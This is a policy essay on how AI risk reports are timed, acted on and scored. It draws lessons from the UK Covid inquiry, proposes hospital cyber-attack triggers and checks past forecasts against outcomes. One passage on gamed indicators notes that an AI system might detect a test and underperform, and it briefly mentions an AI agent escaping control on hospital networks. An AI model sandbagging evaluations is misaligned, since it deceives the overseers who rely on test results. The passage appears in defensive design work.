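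Good reviewers are harder to find than money. At least three people, Yoshua Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, serve on the UN Panel and also contribute to the International AI Safety Report. People like them can't review something every month. Under a layered timetable, they could concentrate on the yearly and three-yearly volumes while younger specialists checked the updates. Some errors would get through. The publisher could keep a public log of corrections so that readers can see how often this happens, and slow down if it happens too much.

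Each layer also needs translating. The UK government added Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish translations of the first International AI Safety Report's summary to its web page on 18 February 2025, a week after the Paris summit where delegates had discussed the report. A four-page quarterly update is cheap to translate, but a slow translation would be out of date when it arrived.

Readers are already tired of reports, and more layers could make this worse. Between October 2025 and September 2026, an official who followed general-purpose AI for a British minister had at least eight official publications to read: the two updates, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the second International AI Safety Report, the OECD's scenarios, the UK's scenarios, the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* and its brief. A publisher can reduce the burden by keeping the same headings in every edition, listing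 changes on the first page, and sending readers only what they need. A hospital's security team needs the dataset and the briefs, while a department planning school buildings can manage with the long-range volume and perhaps one page a year.

### Whether overlapping reports help

When several reports on the same subject rest on different evidence, comparing them can reveal mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, applied METR's method to its own set of tasks and found that the length of cybersecurity task that AI can complete was doubling about every eight months. It called eight months an upper bound, so its result is compatible with the Panel's four to seven months, and the two sets of tests together are better evidence of rapid exponential growth than either alone.

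The overlap between the two international reports is less useful because both mostly summarise other people's research, and the UN Panel cites Bengio and colleagues for its claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

Overlap can also confuse people when reports use different measures. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete tasks of over two hours, but in the February 2026 edition they put the figure at about half an hour. The figure fell because the measure changed, not because AI got worse. The first was for a 50% success rate, while the second was for what agents could do "reliably", presumably at a higher success rate. If one team can give the false impression of a decline within four months, separate teams will do so more often.

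According to Bommasani, parallel work is generally good for gathering evidence but can be harmful when people are trying to form a consensus, because it fragments their collective view. On that basis, governments should keep funding several testing bodies, but ask the two international reports to use one dataset and one glossary. The reports would then work from the same figures, and ministers could focus on any disagreement about what those figures mean.

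The two publishers could also space out their reports. If the next International AI Safety Report appears in February 2027 and the Panel's full report in May, governments will get two large assessments within three months and then possibly none for nine months. Moving one to the autumn could cut the longest wait to six or seven months at no extra cost. But both publishers time their reports for summits, where ministers are paying attention, and neither controls when the summits take place.

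## Getting governments and the public to use the report

A government can agree with a risk report and still do very little about it. In the UK, for example, an influenza pandemic had topped the national risk assessment for over a decade when Covid-19 arrived. A public inquiry later questioned ministers and officials about what they had done with the warning, and its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's own exercise in 2016 had shown that the country was not ready for an influenza pandemic either.

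### Two scenarios with nothing between them

The 2019 assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease.

| | Deaths in the UK | Other casualties or cases |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic (scenario) | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Any other new infectious disease (scenario) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Covid-19, to June 2023 | Over 225,000 | 22 million officially recorded |

Covid-19 killed over 1,100 times as many people as the second scenario allowed for. The health department had based that scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused a much smaller outbreak in 2002 and 2003. The department's expert advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond such an outbreak. Planners still concluded from the low figure that only influenza needed pandemic-scale planning. The official in charge of civil emergencies told the inquiry that her team lacked the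 capacity for many more scenarios.

The influenza scenario also left out anything the government might do to stop the disease, so officials planned to cope with mass illness and death and gave little thought to preventing them. Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, raised the general problem with the Prime Minister in 2013 and with officials twice in 2014. South Korea, by contrast, built isolation rooms and a network of testing laboratories after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015.

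Hallett found three other faults. The assessors had barely considered how the response to a pandemic could cause economic and social damage, or how much worse poor and unhealthy people would fare. They also failed to connect the risk to what the country could do about it. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly cited a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received one that covered the whole UK, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Writers of an AI report should read a developer's plan for an escaped agent before stating that the developer has one.

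Hallett wants officials to give less weight to likelihood because unlikely disasters happen too, which is a sound reason to keep a catastrophic risk on the list. But a ministry that can fund only three of ten precautions still needs some idea of which disasters are more likely, and the most damaging mistake here was using one scenario to represent every kind of pandemic.

### Fourteen unfinished lessons

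In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

Ministers discussed the exercise four months later. They agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, and officials then left all three ideas out of their work plan. The ministers' committee never met again. The board of officials responsible for the work was due to finish in early 2018, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, with the pandemic under way, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

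Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Hallett did not accept this as a full explanation, because that work would have missed its deadline anyway. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit" by adding about 15,000 staff whom the government could redeploy. The extra staff helped, but they could not make up for the lack of a mass testing system.

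Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had been reassured that a board existed to deal with the 22 lessons, but he would have learned more by asking how many of them it had completed.

Secrecy made things worse. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. It did not hear about a separate 2016 exercise on MERS until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing quarantine might be important would have changed local planning.

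### What the government changed

Hallett gave the UK's governments six months to respond. The UK government replied on 16 January 2025, two days before the deadline, according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with her ten recommendations but agreed less on the details.

| Hallett's recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A Cabinet-level committee chaired by the Prime Minister or deputy | Created a committee in July 2024, chaired by a senior Cabinet Office minister |
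| Stop making a single department responsible for emergencies that affect the whole country | Kept the system, with a larger role for the Cabinet Office |
| Stop relying on single worst-case scenarios | Promised more prominent alternatives, but kept a "reasonable worst case" as the benchmark for general capabilities |
| Assess long-term risks as well as short-term ones | Set up a separate process for chronic risks |
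| Create an independent statutory body on preparedness | Sidestepped the proposal |

Hallett had called the independent body her most important recommendation (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The government also promised to pilot, by 2026, assessing risks by how prepared the country is for them instead of how likely they are. That could have exposed the gap before 2020, because an entry saying the country isn't ready for an influenza pandemic is less reassuring than one giving a probability.

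The next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place on three days in autumn 2025, and its live phase ended on 30 October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Hallett had recommended publishing the findings of every exercise within three months. The government instead planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026 and a full report that winter, according to a minister's statement to the House of Lords in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. It did use early findings in its new pandemic strategy, which replaced one from 2011. But the three-month rule has little force if a government can delay a report by adding another phase to the exercise. Publishing a short report after each phase would solve this.

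### An owner, a date and a hearing

The health department was the named owner of the pandemic risk, but it could not make the Home Office build health checks at the border or make the Treasury pay for people to stay at home. The government's defence of this system is reasonable, since the department that deals with a subject every day knows it best. An owner therefore needs both expertise and quick access to someone who can overrule other departments. An AI agent out of control on hospital networks would involve at least the ministries for health, technology and policing, so a register should list the responsible minister and the person who settles disputes between ministries.

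A duty to reply makes a report harder for a government to ignore quietly. The law firm Harper Macleod notes that the recommendations of British public inquiries are not legally binding, so Hallett's six-month deadline depended on the government's goodwill. The Climate Change Act 2008 is stronger because it requires the government to respond by 15 October each year to a progress report that the Climate Change Committee, an independent adviser, must produce by 30 June. No government has a similar duty to respond to either of the two international AI reports.

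A government that must respond to the report by a deadline can still reject its findings, but if it gives reasons, critics can challenge them. In a useful reply, the government would accept or reject each finding and, for each one it accepts, name the official responsible for acting on it, give a completion date and state the cost.

Parliament can then check whether the work happened. Hallett proposed that each government report to its legislature at least every three years. The reports would compare the cost of accepting a risk with the cost of reducing it, and set deadlines. In July 2025 an MP asked the government for target dates for its unfinished commitments. The minister pointed to regular progress updates, which are useful, but a promise of updates is easier to keep than a target date. The government has also begun to track inquiry recommendations on public dashboards, described in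 the UK Government's *Public inquiry recommendations and the government's response*.

Three years between hearings is far too long for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in that time. A parliamentary committee could hold a yearly session and call the minister in sooner if a measurement passes an agreed threshold. The Bank of England already works under a rule like this, so nobody has to decide whether a missed inflation target is serious enough to explain. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do.

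### A trigger for hospitals

The UK government uses its AI scenarios to ask departments what they would need to measure to know which future is arriving, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A trigger is a commitment to act when such a measurement reaches an agreed value. The government's new plans for catastrophic risks include trigger points for moving to a centrally led response, but those mostly help once an emergency has begun. Long-term risks need triggers that start preparations before then.

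Suppose again that hospitals could not contain an AI agent capable of a 40-hour break-in. Protecting them means keeping backups off the main network and rehearsing three days of work on paper, which takes nine months. Test results take another two months to reach the ministry. The trigger then has to come 11 months before AI reaches the 40-hour level:

trigger = 40 / 2^(11/d)

d is the number of months it takes for the length of break-in to double. The trigger is about 15 hours if d is eight and about six hours if d is four. The ministry chooses the six-hour trigger because starting early wastes some money, while starting late could close emergency departments.

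| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Length of break-in, in skilled human hours, that the best available AI system completes half the time |
| Measured by | UK AI Security Institute, using tasks it keeps secret |
| Threshold | Six hours |
| Responsible body | Department of Health and Social Care, with the Cabinet Office able to direct other departments |
| Action | Release money already set aside; every hospital separates its backups and completes the rehearsal within nine months |
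| If the minister declines | She gives Parliament her reasons within 30 days |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks in February 2026. Break-ins require somewhat different skills, and the 40 hours is an invented figure, but a real ministry that did this calculation today might well find that AI had already passed the trigger. When a technology improves this fast, the delays can use up all the warning time. In that case, the ministry should start work immediately rather than choose a higher threshold.

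The ministry should need little evidence to take cheap precautions that are useful anyway, such as backups. It would want stronger evidence before disconnecting hospitals from a shared supplier, because that would disrupt patients' care.

### When the indicator is gamed or late

Once a figure has consequences, people have a reason to influence it. A developer who expects new restrictions could give the testers a weaker version of its system or delay their access. The system might also detect the test and underperform. A ministry short of money could dispute the margin of error to put off acting until the next budget.

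Testing an AI on secret tasks makes the results more reliable, as does testing a version without the safeguards that normally make it refuse. A second indicator, such as the number of confirmed AI break-ins at companies, would be harder for a developer to manipulate. Suppose each indicator has a 70% chance of detecting the danger in time and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent. At least one would then detect the danger 91% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 19%. These figures don't hold if both indicators rely on what the same developer chooses to disclose, because their errors are then not independent.

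The ministry could also treat a missing or inconclusive result as if the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. This rule would give developers a reason to provide evidence quickly, but some precautions would turn out to be unnecessary.

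Counts of real incidents are the indicators most likely to arrive too late. Australia learned of the Medicare breach months late, and by the time a hospital reports an attack, patients may already have suffered. Any action that depends on a trigger therefore also needs a fixed deadline. For example, hospitals could be required to separate their backups by the end of 2027 whatever the tests show, and the trigger could only move that date earlier. A faulty indicator could then delay the work only until the deadline.

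### How people react to warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as some critics worry. In three survey experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout.

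This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show what happens inside a government. A civil service team may have enough staff to work on only one problem, as Yellowhammer showed, even though readers can worry about two at once. The experiments also measured reactions to only a few headlines, and years of warnings could have a different effect.

How people judge the danger depends on the time span they are asked about. In 2023 Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 US adults. Around 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. The survey measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether telling people that advanced AI will arrive sooner would change their minds.

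Climate research offers a rough guide to how the public might respond to warnings about AI. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer in time and place strengthened belief in it by 2.3%. A message designed to cause negative emotions increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, but no intervention made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Opinions about AI are newer and might shift more easily, but giving a nearer date for the risks will probably have only a small effect on public behaviour.

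Frightening messages work to some extent. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies with over 27,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which means the average person who saw the message would score above about 61% of those who did not. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Such advice is easy to give about smoking or seat belts, but hardly anyone can personally prevent a loss of control over AI. A report for the public could instead tell a nurse what to ask her hospital, or a voter what to ask a candidate.

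People may also accept a report's account of today's AI but doubt its account of the future. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The gap does not show which group is right, because staff have seen more of the technology but also have careers and often money invested in its success. It suggests that more test results will not persuade a sceptical reader about 2030. The writers need to explain why they expect progress to continue and what would change their minds.

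Public discussions give people more chance to explain themselves than surveys do, and can uncover questions that officials had not thought to ask. The Government Office for Science published public engagement work of this kind to accompany its first set of AI scenarios, which it built in 2023. Officials cannot use such discussions to measure how much a message changes opinion without a comparison group that did not hear it.

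### Warnings that change what happens

Suppose a panel puts the chance of a major AI attack on hospitals at 30% if nobody acts and 10% if the government protects them. If the panel thinks there is a 70% chance that the government will act, its overall forecast is:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16

A newspaper could report any of the three figures as the risk. If the report gives only the 30% figure, and the government then acts and no attack comes, the panel will look alarmist. If it gives only the 16% figure, a minister might conclude that the danger is modest and do nothing, in which case the risk is actually 30%. The writers should publish both conditional figures and state which action accounts for the difference.

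The millennium bug shows how hard it is to judge a warning afterwards. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers warned that the programs would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people decided that the warning had been a hoax, although engineers had found and fixed many real faults. However, some countries that spent much less also had few serious problems, so part of the money was probably wasted. The lack of failures could not show how much of the repair work had been needed. Hospitals that find weaknesses after an AI warning should therefore record them, because those records may be the only evidence of what the warning prevented.

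Warnings about a dangerous technology can also encourage people to build it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. By 1942 Germany had given up on producing a bomb in time for the war, but the United States went on to build one. Something similar may have happened with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to speed up its development. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the technology and helping the AI company DeepMind get funding. This was only Altman's opinion, and he was partly teasing, but he was well placed to know why people had started trying to build AI.

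Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled such a race in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team chooses how much safety work to skip to move faster. In the model, danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Real governments have more options than the model allows, including negotiation, and knowing that a rival is far behind could reassure them. Even so, report writers should be cautious about ranking countries by AI capability. The hospital trigger depends only on what the best system can do, so using it doesn't require knowing which country developed that system. A table comparing countries' safeguards would be more useful, because it would encourage them to compete on safety.

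### False alarms and silence

In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the US government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The government stopped the programme when doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. Hallett warns that raising the alarm without good cause makes people cynical about later, more serious outbreaks.

The best evidence on how false alarms affect people's response to warnings comes from tornadoes, because there are enough warnings to compare places. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than expected. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although their impressions of how often alarms were false had little to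 do with the true rate. Tornado warnings come from one trusted service and concern the next few minutes, whereas AI warnings come from many groups and concern the coming decades. One group's mistake could easily damage the others' credibility.

Even a good warning system will produce false alarms. If a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the damage is above 5%. At 5%, 19 out of 20 warnings would be false alarms, but acting on all 20 would cost £200 million, the same as the damage from ignoring them. Forecasters should explain this before they issue the first warning, because it will sound like an excuse after several false alarms.

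The harm done by staying silent about a risk is harder to see. In 2009, after months of small tremors around the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official told residents that the situation was favourable. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Courts convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, then cleared the scientists on appeal. The scientists could not have predicted the earthquake, but the official did not need to reassure residents.

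People who know of a danger often have good reasons to keep quiet. Hallett observes that countries have little incentive to report a disease outbreak, because they risk economic damage and stigma. An AI developer that discloses an incident runs the same risks if its competitors stay silent. Officials also know that they will be blamed for a false alarm, while the public may never find out if they fail to give a warning that was needed. A government could hold officials more equally accountable for both mistakes by requiring them to record each decision not to warn, with the evidence and their reasons, and by publishing the record after two years.

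## Checking past projections against what happened

People who write risk reports can check their projections years later against what happened, but few do. This record is readers' best guide to how much they should trust the next edition.

### How to score a report

Scoring starts before publication, when forecasters write down each claim with its date, its deadline, any probability, and the source that will settle it. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, of the funder Open Philanthropy, looked for old long-range forecasts to score and found many were too vague to judge. AI companies' forecasts have the same problem. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but its author had to pin down the definition before anyone could judge the forecast. He also wished Anthropic had predicted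 some intermediate steps, which readers could have checked sooner.

For a yes-or-no forecast, the Brier score, where lower is better, is:

score = (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters gain nothing on average by misreporting what they think. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

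A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone who predicts every January that no country will leave the European Union that year will nearly always be right. Scorers therefore compare forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming no change or continuing the recent trend:

skill = 1 − (forecasters' score / simple rule's score)

A panel that scores 0.15 on questions where the rule scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.25. If its skill is below zero, the panel did worse than the rule, and the ministry could have used the rule without paying for a panel.

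Checking a projection takes an extra step, rerunning it with the true values of its assumptions, because the assumptions, the model, or both can be wrong. Suppose a 2026 report assumes that 30 criminal groups will each attack hospitals eight times in 2030 and succeed 6% of the time, which gives 14.4 successful attacks. The true number turns out to be 22. If police records show that there were 45 groups, rerunning the calculation with that number gives 21.6, so nearly all of the error came from the assumed number of groups. The next report should estimate the number of groups differently and keep the rest of the method.

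Rerunning a model tests it only under the conditions that occurred. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025), which studies epidemic projections, shows that two models can be equally accurate at the vaccination level a country reached but differ in accuracy at higher or lower levels. A minister deciding whether to pay for more vaccination needs accurate projections for a level that nobody observed.

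### Why one outcome can't confirm a small probability

Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance this decade and another gives it 0.1%. If no catastrophe occurs, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.000001, and both forecasts look excellent. But that outcome is only 1.009 times as probable if the lower figure is right, so it gives almost no reason to believe one expert over the other. It would take about 330 independent decades without a catastrophe to favour the 0.1% estimate by 20 to 1.

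Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first expert's estimate by ten to one, even though her Brier score is 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible. An event with a 1% chance happens one time in a hundred, so the catastrophe wouldn't prove her estimate wrong, though people would probably say it had.

Scorers can check low-probability forecasts by pooling them. If a panel gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1% chance, about ten should happen, and if 50 do, the panel has underestimated the risk. This method doesn't work for catastrophic AI risks, because there are only a few of them and they share causes.

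### Population and climate

In 1958 the UN projected that 6.28 billion people would be alive in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so a projection made more than 40 years earlier was only 2% too high. A review by the US National Research Council in 2000 found that most of the UN's projections for that year were within about 4% of the actual figure.

Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. The same review found that projections for individual countries were off by an average of 4.8% after five years and 17% after 30, so the accuracy of the world total is little help to a minister planning schools for one country. The record would also look much worse if it started a little earlier. In 1945, before death rates in poor countries fell sharply, the American demographer Frank Notestein projected a world population of 3.3 billion for 2000, just over half the true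 number.

Climate models have the best-documented record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, against later measurements. Ten were consistent with the measurements, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, for example, projected about 50% too much warming. Its physics was much more accurate than that, and most of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many of the refrigerant gases that governments soon restricted.

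This is strong evidence that the models get the link between emissions and global temperature about right. It is weaker evidence about rainfall in a particular region, which is what a farmer or a water company needs. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, 2026) sets out a way to test models on regional temperature and rainfall without waiting until mid-century. It scores models against observations after 2015 that the modellers did not use, and on how well they reproduce ancient climates such as the last ice age. It also tests models that learn from data by giving them only the historical part of a simulated climate and having them predict its future. AI forecasters can also hold back recent data for testing, but they have no equivalent of ancient climates to test on and no trusted simulator of AI progress.

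### Solar power and public debt

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016.

The IEA says in its defence that it was projecting the effect of particular policies, and that governments then did far more for solar power than it had assumed. That explains part of the error. But for years, new editions projected that yearly installations would level off, while actual installations kept rising. If the IEA had checked its previous edition against actual installations, it would have asked why. The cost of solar power was also falling much faster than modellers expected. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%,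 but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

Energy forecasters have also overestimated growth. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, about ten times what the world had built by then.

Budget offices have a poor record even over ten years. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that the US government would run surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6 trillion. New laws, including tax cuts and war spending, account for most of the difference, and CBO must assume that laws stay the same. But roughly $3 trillion came from errors in its economic and other technical assumptions, more than half of the surplus it had projected.

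In Britain, the OBR's first long-term report, in 2011, projected that debt would fall to around 60% of GDP by the mid-2020s, but it was about 95%. Productivity grew much more slowly than the OBR expected, and the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis added a lot of borrowing. Fiscal projections tend to underestimate debt, because a banking crisis or a pandemic can add 20% of GDP to it within a couple of years, and hardly anything reduces it that fast.

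### Politics and technology over 25 years

Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next five, ten and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. The nuclear result is encouraging for AI reports because it shows that expertise can help over decades. It may not carry over to AI, however, because a weapons programme takes years, needs large factories and leaves traces, while a developer can train a new AI system in months.

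Reviews of technology forecasts have found large differences in accuracy between fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. He credited the steady, exponential improvement in computing. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored military forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 and also found a large difference in accuracy between information technology and physical technology.

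This record gives some support to forecasts that extend AI trends, because the supply of computing power is one of their main inputs. But Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted how people would use machines if computing kept getting cheaper, and did not have to predict what a machine cleverer than its users would do.

### AI forecasts with dates on them

Forecasts about AI have a reputation for being too optimistic, and the older ones deserve it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. The theorem prediction was arguably met in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra, though by a strict standard it was not met until 2026. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep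 learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals in Britain and the United States are still short of radiologists.

More recent forecasts have missed in both directions.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | 2022 | Gold-level result in July 2025 | Too slow |
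| AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by 2026 | 2024 | At most $60 billion in March 2026 | Too fast |
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | April 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| AI speeds up AI progress by at least 1.7 times by November 2026: under 4% | August 2026 | About 1.7 times, inferred from METR's estimate | Too slow |

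The Olympiad forecasts come from the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's 38 settled questions and found that participants had underestimated AI on all four mathematics and language tests. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The same people were far too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

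Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat a simple rule of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Much of what a long-range report covers is similar, so the report should print the simple rule's forecast beside its own.

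Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast revenue of $100 billion in his 2024 essay on the race to advanced AI. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of the essay, does not count this forecast as a success, even though revenue grew fast enough to make headlines.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough dated predictions for other people to check. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. Scores on the programming test had risen only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, and the leading developer was at most two months ahead of its rivals rather than the predicted three to nine. The 65% figure is averaged by category because seven of the 15 measurements were about computing power. Counting each measurement equally gives 75%.

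In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Even in the most aggressive version of the August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening.

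The February grade covers many quantities, while the November one covers a single quantity that the team inferred from METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. That estimate is very uncertain, so the November grade is too. The three results therefore don't form a single trend from 65% to over 100%. The November result is still a serious miss for a model that was less than three months old.

Others have made similar checks. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress than *AI 2027*, wrote a year later that many of its predictions looked uncomfortably close to reality. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one survey's median forecasts for test scores were mostly accurate, but the same forecasters had predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has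 graded 69 of its one-year predictions and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Publishing the misses is admirable, but the predictions had no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether 48% is a good score, since a cautious author could get 90% by predicting things that everybody expects.

### Mathematics as a test of expectations

AI solved many open mathematical problems in 2026. The best evidence of what people had expected concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Humans had solved one of them by 2025.

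In August and September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel estimated when AI would solve one, or substantially help to. The results are in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP being the name of the panel. A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal check by computer. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and other people soon confirmed that it passed such a check too, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

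The panel's forecasts can be compared with a simple rule. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after someone proposed them. If that applies independently to each of the six remaining problems, the chance that somebody solves at least one within t years is:

P = 1 − 2^(−6t/100)

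| By the end of | Experts' median for AI | Simple rule, for anybody | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 47% | 0.16 |

The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 almost match the historical rate at which people solve such problems. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the median expert expected AI to make little difference before 2030. A single event settled all three forecasts, so the three scores count the same mistake three times.

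The panellists' reasons are more informative than the scores. Many who gave low probabilities thought solving such a problem would take a new kind of AI, or pointed out that only one had been solved in 25 years. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its partners were close to solving one problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year and a half. He was right about the problem and off by about two months on the date, but a different company solved it.

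Some low forecasts had nothing to do with AI's ability. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question required an award, a proof published in September 2026 could not count before September 2028, and the 10% forecast for 2027 would score an excellent 0.01. A grader has to determine whether the panel was asked about a proof or an award before calling any forecast wrong.

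Public forecasting sites show the same sensitivity to wording. On Metaculus, a question posted by isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem, with no deadline. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave this a 38% chance. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, which includes time for journal publication.

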